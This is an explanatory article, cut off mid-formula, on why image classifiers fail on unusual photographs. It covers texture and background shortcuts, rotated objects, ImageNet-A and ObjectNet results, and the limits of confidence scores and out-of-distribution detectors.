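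Changing only the wording of the instructions moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Instructions were often better at steering models towards texture than towards shape. The image features must therefore contain information about both shape and texture, and the language part of the model affects which one the answer reflects. If this also holds for real objects, a model that calls a spotted sofa a leopard may still have detected the sofa's shape.

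Training can bring a network's shape bias close to the human level. Babies at first see blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* by degrading a network's training pictures and gradually improving them. Their control, a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million normal pictures, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the new training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A second version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a third reached a shape bias of 0.90.

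Contrast mattered more than blur. In a separate comparison, a network with a normal shape bias of 0.34 reached 0.41 when only the sharpness changed over time, and 0.73 when only the contrast did. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strong low-frequency parts of an image carry its overall structure, while faint ones carry little beyond texture.

Adding language to the training may have a similar effect. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a clear shift towards classifying by shape on images that combine one class's shape with another's texture, though the experiments used a modified form of TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

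A network with a high shape bias can still be bad at recognising shapes. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which the parts of a scene are arranged to form a larger shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures had done well on the texture test but found the shape in only 14.3% of these. GPT-4o found it in 15.2% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, although the prompt told them to look for one. The best network with the baby-like training reached 36.2%. These pictures are much harder than a sofa in a living room, and stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a patterned sofa.

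### Sheep indoors and an elephant in the living room

The setting can act as a shortcut, just as a texture can. In 2018 Janelle Shane, who writes about machine-learning mistakes, published examples in *Do Neural Nets Dream of Electric Sheep?* Image-captioning software reported sheep in pictures of empty green hills. When people held sheep in their arms, it called them dogs. Shane chose the pictures to make a point and did not measure an error rate, but together the mistakes suggest that the software relied more on the hills than on the animal to identify sheep.

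Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a similar example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, also from 2018. Clarifai recognised cows on a pasture but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. Their main experiment used pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed position. Because the background hardly changes, a network can learn which animals usually appear in front of which trees. Networks trained on pictures from one group of locations made many more errors on the same species at new locations than on new pictures from the training locations.

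A new location also brings different lighting, distances and camera angles, so the background may not explain the whole drop. Moving one object within one picture gives more control. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos did this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) with object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object and label it. They pasted an elephant from one photograph into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and changed its label in others. Other objects in the room also lost their labels or got different ones, even when the elephant did not cover them.

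The elephant test shows that an object can affect the labels of things some distance away, but it is less clear that the unlikely setting was the cause. A pasted elephant also has sharp edges and the wrong lighting and size, which might cause errors too. The effect also depended on the elephant's exact position, even though an elephant is about equally unlikely in every part of a living room. A good control would be to paste in a chair cut out just as roughly and see whether it causes fewer errors.

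### When is context good evidence?

Using the setting is often sensible, and people do it too. In a blurred picture of a farm, a brown shape in a field is more likely to be a cow than a bear, and a person who ignored the setting would make more mistakes. Beery's cows on a beach are rare, so a classifier that uses the pasture may well score better on average than one that ignores it.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cow and dog pictures, and 0.1% of the cow pictures and 5% of the dog pictures show a beach. A beach then favours "dog" by 50 to 1. Using this ratio is correct as long as the pictures the classifier receives come from the same mix, but it can cause errors when the mix changes.

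Suppose the classifier is used on a beach where cows and dogs appear equally often. The beach should no longer favour either animal, but the classifier still multiplies the odds for "dog" by 50. If the animal is clearly visible and its features favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1, the classifier still favours "cow" by 20 to 1. If the picture is dark and the features favour "cow" by only 10 to 1, the classifier favours "dog" by 5 to 1. The outdated ratio therefore does the most harm when the object is hard to see, which is also when context would normally be most useful.

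A classifier can make two separate mistakes here. It can rely on a link between object and setting that no longer holds, which better features can outweigh but don't remove. It can also get too little information from the object itself, as with the sofa, whose armrests and cushions should be enough to identify it. A person who didn't know about the farm might make the first mistake on a dark beach, and might even be right to bet on "dog". Calling a clearly visible cow a dog because it is standing on sand is the second mistake, which no reasonable use of context excuses.

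Whether guessing from the setting is useful also depends on the user's goal. It usually helps to sort a photo album, but it is unsuitable for counting animals that have strayed onto a beach, because the user is looking for the unusual cases.

### Familiar objects at odd angles

An object's position can also make it hard to recognise, even without a misleading texture or background. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, in many positions. They reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a network which easily recognised the objects in normal positions misclassified 97% of the space of possible poses. That figure is specific to their objects, range of positions and network. In a later study by Abbas and Deny, a much larger network, trained on 300 million pictures, failed on only 14.5% of random rotations.

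Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people as well as AI models in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, without any background. For each picture, people and AI models chose between the right name and a wrong one that EfficientNet, the large network just mentioned, had ranked highly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

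| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 0.15 seconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

About half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet had misclassified, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. On the other half, which are a fairer test, the five image networks averaged 80.0% and people were close to 100%. So the selection accounts for only part of the gap.

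People needed time to do well. With an unlimited view they took about two seconds on average, and at 0.04 seconds they did hardly better than the networks. But people and networks made different mistakes, and the networks agreed with each other about which pictures were difficult much more than they agreed with people. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, and Ollikka and colleagues suspect this is because its legs look like matchsticks. People had little trouble with it even at a glance, since its overall structure rules out a matchstick. If the legs did cause the error, a local detail outweighed the whole object here too, although nobody had changed the stretcher's surface or put it in a strange place.

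Adding more training pictures is hard in this case. In their earlier study, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny point out that it would require a very large number of photographs of objects in unusual positions. Turning existing photographs on their side is easy and helps with objects turned in the same way. It helps much less when the object rotates towards or away from the camera, because that reveals sides the original photograph doesn't show.

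Gemini's result shows that a model can get close to human accuracy on this test, but Ollikka and colleagues couldn't determine why it did so much better than the others. They suggest that a vision-language model may be able to reconsider the picture in light of the two names, as a person can. But GPT-4o and Claude had the same opportunity, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Two tests of later models measure how well they judge orientation, rather than how well they name objects. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models can tell how far a photograph has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), and found that they struggle. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tested 24 models on questions about the orientation of objects and reported poor results overall, with closed models doing better than open ones. A model could fail both tests and still recognise an upside-down chair, since naming the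 chair doesn't require knowing which way up it is. These results are poor evidence about whether the models of 2025 and 2026 still misname objects in unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 Flash had nearly solved that problem in 2024, at least for single objects with two names to choose from.

### Confidence in a few pixels

If local cues are enough for a label, a classifier might not need anything recognisable. Carter and colleagues tested this in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021). They removed pixels from a picture, starting with those that mattered least to the network's prediction, for as long as the network stayed confident in its label. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, still gave confident answers when 95% of the pixels were gone. People could not tell what the remaining 51 or so pixels showed. Carter and colleagues call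 this overinterpretation, meaning that the network is confident although the remaining pixels contain nothing that a person would accept as a reason for the label.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on pictures with 95% of their pixels missing, and these networks still classified similar fragments of test pictures accurately. The remaining pixels therefore contain information about the label that carries over to new pictures from the same collection. The researchers trained new networks because the original one had never trained on anything like these fragments, so its confidence on them might not indicate how it handles complete pictures.

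Some of that information may come from the selection, however. The first network chose which pixels to keep after processing the whole picture, so the positions of those pixels could reveal its answer. BagNets avoid this problem because nobody selects their patches in advance, and their 70% accuracy on ImageNet also suggests that small pieces are informative. But a 9 × 9 patch of fur would mean something to a person, so BagNets are better evidence for local cues than for meaningless ones.

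Unlike the other shortcuts, overinterpretation doesn't show up in a normal test, because a pattern of stray pixels that predicts the label in the training pictures will usually also predict it in test pictures from the same collection. A person checking the results would at least find a leopard-print sofa strange, but a picture that gets the right label because of a few pixels in one corner looks like a success.

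Small changes to the visible area of a photograph can reveal such dependence. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) cropped every possible square of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs and checked whether the right label was among a network's top five. They then moved each square by one pixel or made it two pixels smaller. Even when the squares covered most of the photograph, shrinking them could change ResNet's answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, in almost one case in 50. People could hardly see the difference between the two versions. Adding cropped pictures to the training set of a smaller network made these flips less common, but many remained.

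## How often do ordinary photographs defeat image classifiers?

The examples of the leopard-print sofa and the cows on the beach show that a classifier can fail on an unusual photograph, but not how often this happens. A standard accuracy test is not much better for estimating the failure rate, because many kinds of unusual photograph are too rare to appear in it reliably.

### What fifty pictures can miss

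Researchers usually score classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of the 1,000 classes. Suppose 1% of all alligator photographs show the animal swimming. If the 50 alligators are a random sample, the chance that none of them is swimming is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

If one alligator photograph in 100 shows the animal swimming, the test sample would include no swimming alligators about 60% of the time, and a classifier could fail on all such pictures without losing a point. The sample would need 299 pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one. For something that occurs in one photograph in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 pictures.

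Even a perfect score on 50 pictures is weak evidence. A classifier that misclassifies 5.8% of alligator pictures would still get all 50 right about one time in 20.

Pooling the classes helps only if someone knows which condition to look for. If 1% of the photographs in every class were foggy, the whole validation set would have about 500 foggy photographs, enough for a good estimate. But ImageNet's labels don't mention fog, so a person would have to find them first. ImageNet photographs also tend to be simple, clear close-ups, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so unusual conditions are probably rarer there than in people's own albums.

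The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, studies a general version of this problem. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a model does something so rare that ordinary sampling would miss it. One of them, importance sampling, draws extra examples of the inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then gives each one less weight. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of a picture $x$, $q(x)$ its probability in the tester's sample, and $F(x)$ equal 1 if the classifier fails on it and 0 otherwise. Then

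$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

Suppose a tester collects 100 alligator photographs, and 50 of them show swimming alligators, although the true share of such photographs is 1%. Each photograph of a swimming alligator gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the classifier fails on 40 of these 50 photographs and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02/100, or 0.8%.

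ARC tested its methods on small language models, using outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Another method, which extrapolates from the model's internal values and needs no example of the failure, also gave better estimates than plain sampling.

These methods are hard to apply to photographs. ARC defined the distributions that generated its inputs, so it knew $p(x)$ exactly. Nobody has such a formula for the world's photographs. A tester could estimate the share of photographs that show swimming alligators by looking through a large random sample, but only after thinking to look for them.

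### How to collect 7,500 failures

Hendrycks and colleagues let a classifier find the difficult pictures for them. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a good classifier should rarely confuse, leaving out classes that overlap (such as "bee" and "honeycomb") or that had changed a lot since 2012 (such as "iPod"). They then built ImageNet-A in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs that users had labelled or tagged, from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. For dragonflies, they got 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist.
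2. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers deleted the picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 dragonflies.
3. Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 pictures of each. This left 1,452 dragonflies, which implies at least 97 different wrong labels for dragonflies alone.
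4. They checked the rest by hand and selected clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. They kept 80 dragonflies and report that they could have kept hundreds more with more time.

The finished set has 7,500 natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs selected because a classifier gets them wrong. The original ImageNet test set would have been too small a source, because Hendrycks and colleagues report that some classes would have had no pictures left after the second step.

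The dragonfly counts give a rough idea of how common such failures are. The filter kept 8,925 pictures, or 11% of the total, but some of them may have wrong tags or show an insect too small or blurred to recognise. Only 80 pictures, or 0.1% of the total, passed the final check. That figure is too low, because the researchers ran out of time and because the third step removed repeated mistakes even when the pictures were clear. So between 0.1% and 11% of these photographs were clear pictures that ResNet-50 got badly wrong. This wide range applies to one insect on one website.

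### Mistakes that networks share

ResNet-50 was certain to fail on these pictures because the researchers removed the ones it classified correctly. But DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network that had no part in the selection, also got only 2.16% right. Classifiers usually get at least 90% right on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes.

If DenseNet-121's mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should have scored about 90% on ImageNet-A too. It scored 2%, so the two networks fail on largely the same pictures. Both learned from the ImageNet training set, so some of their shared weaknesses may come from what that set leaves out.

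Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right, a rough figure for the graduate students who worked on the dataset and had memorised the classes. The hand check also removed pictures that people found hard to recognise, so the high human score is partly a result of the selection. The gap between 2% and 90% shows that thousands of photographs are easy for people and very hard for these networks. It doesn't show how often a network is given one, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected difficult pictures without recording the weights $p(x)/q(x)$ needed to convert their results into a rate.

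Training on more pictures helped somewhat. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in about 21,000 classes, and then on the usual ImageNet. Using roughly ten times as much data raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 11.41%. The best method of altering the existing training pictures, pasting part of one into another, raised it to only 7.3%.

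Changing the network's design helped more. A modified ResNet with 152 layers reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%, both without extra training pictures. A transformer compares distant parts of an image more directly than a convolutional network does. But DeiT was also trained on heavily altered pictures, which may explain part of its gain.

### Finding the object first

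One network labelled a stingray in ImageNet-A "volcano" with 87.8% confidence. Many objects in the dataset are small or appear among other objects. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused many of the errors.

Researchers examined 100 random pictures from the set using heat maps that show which parts of an image contributed most to a network's label. In about 70% of the pictures the network got wrong, the highlighted area didn't overlap the object.

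To test the idea, Li and colleagues used an object detector and took the most confident label from its boxes as the answer for the whole picture. These are some of their results on ImageNet-A:

| Network | Whole picture | Object located first |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 53.95% |

AdvProp is a training method that uses deliberately altered pictures as extra examples. At the time, 53.95% was the best result Li and colleagues knew of for a model trained only on ImageNet.

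A box removes the background, but the detector also enlarges what is inside it. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues had volunteers draw boxes around the objects. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 16.9% when the object stayed at about its original size, and to 25.2% when they also enlarged it. Removing the background therefore seems to have helped more than enlarging the object, but the starting point exaggerates the difference. ResNet-50 scored 0% only because of how the set was made, and just enlarging the whole pictures raised its accuracy to 3.9%, so a few of the 16.9 points might have come from almost any change to the input.

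Backgrounds explain only part of the problem, since the best network still got about 40% of the pictures wrong with boxes drawn by hand. Li and colleagues also made a harder set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by leaving out very small objects, removing much of the background and discarding pictures that ResNet-50 could now recognise. The best network scored 49.6% on it, while two people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Two others were tested but dropped because they couldn't reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the human scores are for people who had learned the 200 classes well.

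The volunteers also removed 127 pictures, about 1.7% of ImageNet-A, because each showed either objects of several classes or an object nobody could recognise. One picture had the label "ambulance" but showed no ambulance. Even a perfect classifier would therefore probably score a little under 100% on the original set.

### Scores since then

Older networks scored low on ImageNet-A, but newer ones do far better on it and on two other difficult sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. For ObjectNet, contributors photographed household objects using assigned positions, backgrounds and viewpoints. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

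| Network | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 81.1% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 91.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 92.2% |
| PE-Core | 89.3% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 92.2% |

The two DINO networks learned from images alone, while SigLIP 2 and PE-Core learned to match images with text, as CLIP did. For each score, researchers kept the network's features $h$ fixed and trained only a new final layer, with weights $w_k$, on ImageNet.

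PE-Core scores 89.0% on ImageNet-A, about the same as the estimate for people and close to its own score on the ordinary validation set. But the ordinary set has 1,000 classes, including many near-identical dog breeds, while ImageNet-A has 200 that are easier to tell apart. The similar scores therefore don't mean that the unusual pictures have become as easy as the ordinary ones.

ObjectNet is better evidence of how often failures occur, because no classifier was used to select its pictures. Even the best of these networks gets about one picture in five wrong. That error rate applies to ObjectNet, where chairs lie on their sides more often than they do in most homes.

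The amount of data, the size and design of the network, and the training method all changed between ResNet-50 and DINOv3. The new networks also received images of at least 448 by 448 pixels, compared with the usual 224 by 224 for ResNet-50. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the extra detail alone would help with small objects. A larger network is not enough by itself, because Web-DINO has about seven billion parameters, as DINOv3 does, but scores only 71.6% on ImageNet-A.

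Two papers from 2026 suggest that learning from captions is especially useful for unfamiliar pictures. *IronViT* compared networks without training them on any labelled ImageNet examples, and PE-Core and SigLIP 2 had the best average scores on tests including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, a classifier built on a smaller version of PE-Core, with 16 training pictures per class, averaged 82.8% on four shifted test sets, compared with 61.6% for the best published method using CLIP. Adding DINOv3's features to PE-Core's lowered the score on all four sets, to an average of 81.8%.

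### Better recognition or more familiar pictures?

A model may score high on an old test only because the test's pictures are no longer unusual for it. The photographs in ImageNet-A came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that large collections of web pictures might come from similar sources. A model trained on such a collection might already have seen the same photographs or very similar ones.

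In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ImageNet-C, a popular test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ordinary ImageNet pictures. These distortions were absent from the ImageNet training set, but the researchers easily found examples in LAION-400M, the large captioned collection described earlier. CLIP may therefore have done well on older tests because it saw similar pictures in training, in which case its results are weak evidence of how well it handles something new.

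Li, Klein and colleagues designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths to pictures from 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds.

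The best person and the best model performed about equally well on three of the distortions, including the mosaics and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The best model did far better than the best person on the other three, including the stickers. The new distortions are probably very rare on the web, so these results are evidence against the view that newer models only do well on distortions that were in their training data.

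The comparison somewhat favours the models. Choosing the best of 58 models gives more chances of a very high score than choosing the best of 19 people. Some distortions may also be less new to the models than they look, because the training method mentioned above, which pastes part of one picture into another, produces something similar to stickers.

The models also made different mistakes from people. Li, Klein and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

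$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right on 80% of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 80% instead, $\kappa$ is 0.375. The values in the study ranged from 0 to about 0.4, much as they had for older models. So a model can match a person's overall score and still fail on pictures that the person finds easy.

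In another experiment, the researchers trained a large model further on 336,000 pictures with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures with stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Gains this large make it plausible that exposure to similar pictures also explains part of the progress on the older tests.

A model may handle fog well because its training data included many foggy pictures. That may not matter to someone who only wants correct labels, but it does matter for pictures that are rare even on the web, because the training data won't include many like them.

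### Distorted pictures and unusual content

LAION-C tests distorted pictures, so its results may not carry over to pictures with unusual content. A LAION-C image covered in stickers is still a typical ImageNet photograph of a dog or a boat underneath. A leopard-print sofa can be hard to classify even in a sharp, well-lit photograph, because the sofa itself is unusual.

Distortions are also easier to learn, because a program can apply the same one to any number of pictures, as Li, Klein and colleagues did with their 336,000. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the rest stayed below 2%. It had only about 30 training pictures per class, so a much larger set might have helped. But training on one dragonfly that the network misclassified as a banana may not help much with the next dragonfly, which might be hard to classify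 for a different reason.

Methods that help with distortions don't necessarily help with unusual content. Training on the repainted pictures from the texture experiments made networks much better at handling artificial distortions but raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Among newer networks, DINOv2 handles the distortions in ImageNet-C better than SigLIP 2 does (an error score of 24.1 against 30.0, where lower is better), but its accuracy on ObjectNet is 12 points lower.

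Ordinary distortions cause some errors even in models trained on web pictures. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of CLIP and DINOv2 with nine common edits, such as compression, brightness changes and blur. A blur resembling frosted glass reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Blur is common on the web, so training on similar pictures evidently doesn't make a model immune to it. The newer models in the table above may do better.

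Liu and colleagues also found that they could predict these losses without knowing the correct labels. They made several edited versions of a picture and measured how far the network's features moved between them. Average accuracy fell roughly linearly as this movement grew. A program can easily blur or compress a picture, but to apply the method to a swimming alligator, someone would need a matching photograph of the same animal on land.

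## Does a classifier's confidence show that an image is unfamiliar?

A classifier that makes mistakes on unusual photographs would do less harm if its confidence dropped on them, because the system could then abstain or ask a person. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an image is, so that the system can tell when to do either. The simplest detector treats low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

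A classifier's confidence gives some indication of whether an image is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 95% on new pictures of those classes and 76% on pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. None of the ten classes was correct for the CIFAR-100 pictures, so 76% was far too high. The average on blurred random noise was 83%, higher than on the photographs of unfamiliar objects.

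The softmax formula allows lower confidence than this. The probabilities must add up to one, but a network with ten labels could give each of them 10%, which is as close as it can get to "none of these". Standard training never teaches it to do so, because every training picture belongs to one of the ten classes and the network is trained to put nearly all the probability on the right one.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

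Hein and colleagues prove that for many networks, confidence eventually rises as images become less and less like the training pictures.

Their proof covers networks that use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. ResNet-50 is one of them. The other steps in such a network are mostly multiplications by fixed weights and additions. As long as no ReLU switches between "zero" and "unchanged", the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

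$$z = Vx + a$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $V$ has one row of weights $v_k$ for each label, and $a$ is a list of constants. $V$ and $a$ change when some ReLUs switch on or off, so the space of possible inputs splits into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula.

Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie on a straight line, or ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of labels $k$ and $j$ is

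$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

and it grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two labels, the softmax formula simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{gap}}}$$

A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. If the constants are small, tripling $\alpha$ is enough to raise the gap from 2 to 6, even though it makes the input less like a training picture. The theorem only requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which is true of practically any trained network.

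The linear growth causes this problem, not softmax alone. Hein and colleagues also analyse an older type of network whose logits depend on how close the input is to stored training examples. When the input is far from all of them, their contributions shrink towards zero, so the logits become equal and the confidence falls to its minimum.

One important limit of the theorem is that pixel values have a maximum, so a ray soon leaves the range of valid images, as Hein and colleagues point out. To test how much this matters, they multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images, so limiting pixel values doesn't remove the problem.

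The theorem also does not cover strange images that lie close to the training pictures. A photograph of a leopard-print sofa, for example, has ordinary brightness and edges and a familiar room around it. If a classifier confidently calls it a leopard, it does so because training gave a large weight to spots. A network whose confidence fell correctly far from the training pictures could make the same error.

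### Meaningless patterns with confident labels

Classifiers can give very confident labels to images in which people can't recognise anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. It randomly altered a population of images and kept each new image that beat the highest confidence so far for some label. One version altered individual pixels and produced images like television static. The other evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns.

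Within 50 generations, each run produced, for every digit, static that a handwritten-digit network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. Regular patterns fooled AlexNet much more easily, reaching a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as its confidence on natural photographs.

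The regular patterns contain some features of the class they are meant to represent. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water. The program only had to produce features that separate a class from the others, so it could leave out the rest of the object. Many patterns repeat such a feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, which fits Khurshudov's suggestion that networks can count the same local evidence repeatedly.

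Patterns for cats and dogs scored lower than most. ImageNet has many breeds, so the network had more training pictures of these animals, which may have made it harder to fool. Softmax could also explain the lower scores, because a pattern that raises the logit for one small, fluffy breed will probably raise the logits for similar breeds too, splitting the probability among them.

These images prove that a classifier can be extremely confident about a meaningless input, but not that this happens often, since a program searched for them over thousands of generations. Nguyen and colleagues tried to block such images by adding a "fooling images" class to the digit network and retraining it. The network learned to recognise the old patterns, but new searches still found others that fooled it, even after many rounds. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting every image below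 some confidence level helps somewhat with unknown objects but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images.

### What calibration promises

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the pictures that get a confidence of 60%, it should be right about 60% of the time. In symbols, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

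Calibration describes an average over a particular mix of images. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 typical pictures a confidence of 90% and gets 900 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. Then someone adds 250 pictures of objects that belong to none of its classes, and it gives these 90% confidence too. It gets all 250 wrong, so its overall accuracy falls to 900 of 1,250, or 72%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

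Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax step. Engineers choose $T$ using ordinary labelled pictures. With two labels and $T = 2$, a gap of 6 becomes 3 and the confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.95, while a gap of 2 becomes 1 and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73. The first picture still has the higher confidence, and would for any $T$, so temperature scaling can't help if the first picture is the unfamiliar one. With more than two labels, the order of the pictures can change, and temperature scaling sometimes helps a little. It still can't undo the effect of distance, because a gap that grows without limit continues to do so when divided by a fixed number.

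### Two measures of a detector

A detector gives each image $x$ a score $s(x)$, here with higher scores for more familiar images. The most common measure of how well it works is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write it as the chance that a random familiar image $x$ scores higher than a random unfamiliar image $x'$, with ties counting half:

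$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x) > s(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x) = s(x')\big)$$

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

A system also needs a threshold, and FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, measures the errors at one particular threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images, and FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts. Other researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, and their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that it wrongly flags. Lower is better in both versions, and a detector that does no better than chance gets 95% on either.

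A detector can have a seemingly respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. When Hein and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to detect CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.856 and the FPR95 was 71.5%.

### How the main detectors work

The maximum softmax probability is just the confidence:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

As in the first section's example, logits of 6, 4 and 3 get the same score as logits of −6, −8 and −9. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

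$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is about 6.17 for the logits 6, 4 and 3, and about −5.83 for −6, −8 and −9. A picture that matches every label badly can therefore get a low energy score even when the classifier's confidence is high. (Papers often define energy with a minus sign, so that low energy means familiar.) Hein and colleagues argue that no method based on the classifier's output can recognise the distant inputs of their theorem. That seems too strong for the energy score, because the theorem only concerns the gaps between logits. If all the logits fall as the input moves out along a ray, the energy score falls too. But if the largest logit rises, the score wrongly indicates that the distant input is extremely familiar. A strong familiar cue, such as the spots on a sofa, can also raise both the energy score and the confidence.

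A third approach ignores the logits and measures distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training set, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features normally vary. The score for an image with features $h$ is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

so only the nearest class counts. The matrix makes the same difference count for more in a feature that rarely varies. If the features vary independently, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the distance for a feature with a variance of 4, but 16 for a feature with a variance of 0.25.

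Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. Engineers add a set of sample outliers to the training pictures and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{known}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{outliers}}$$

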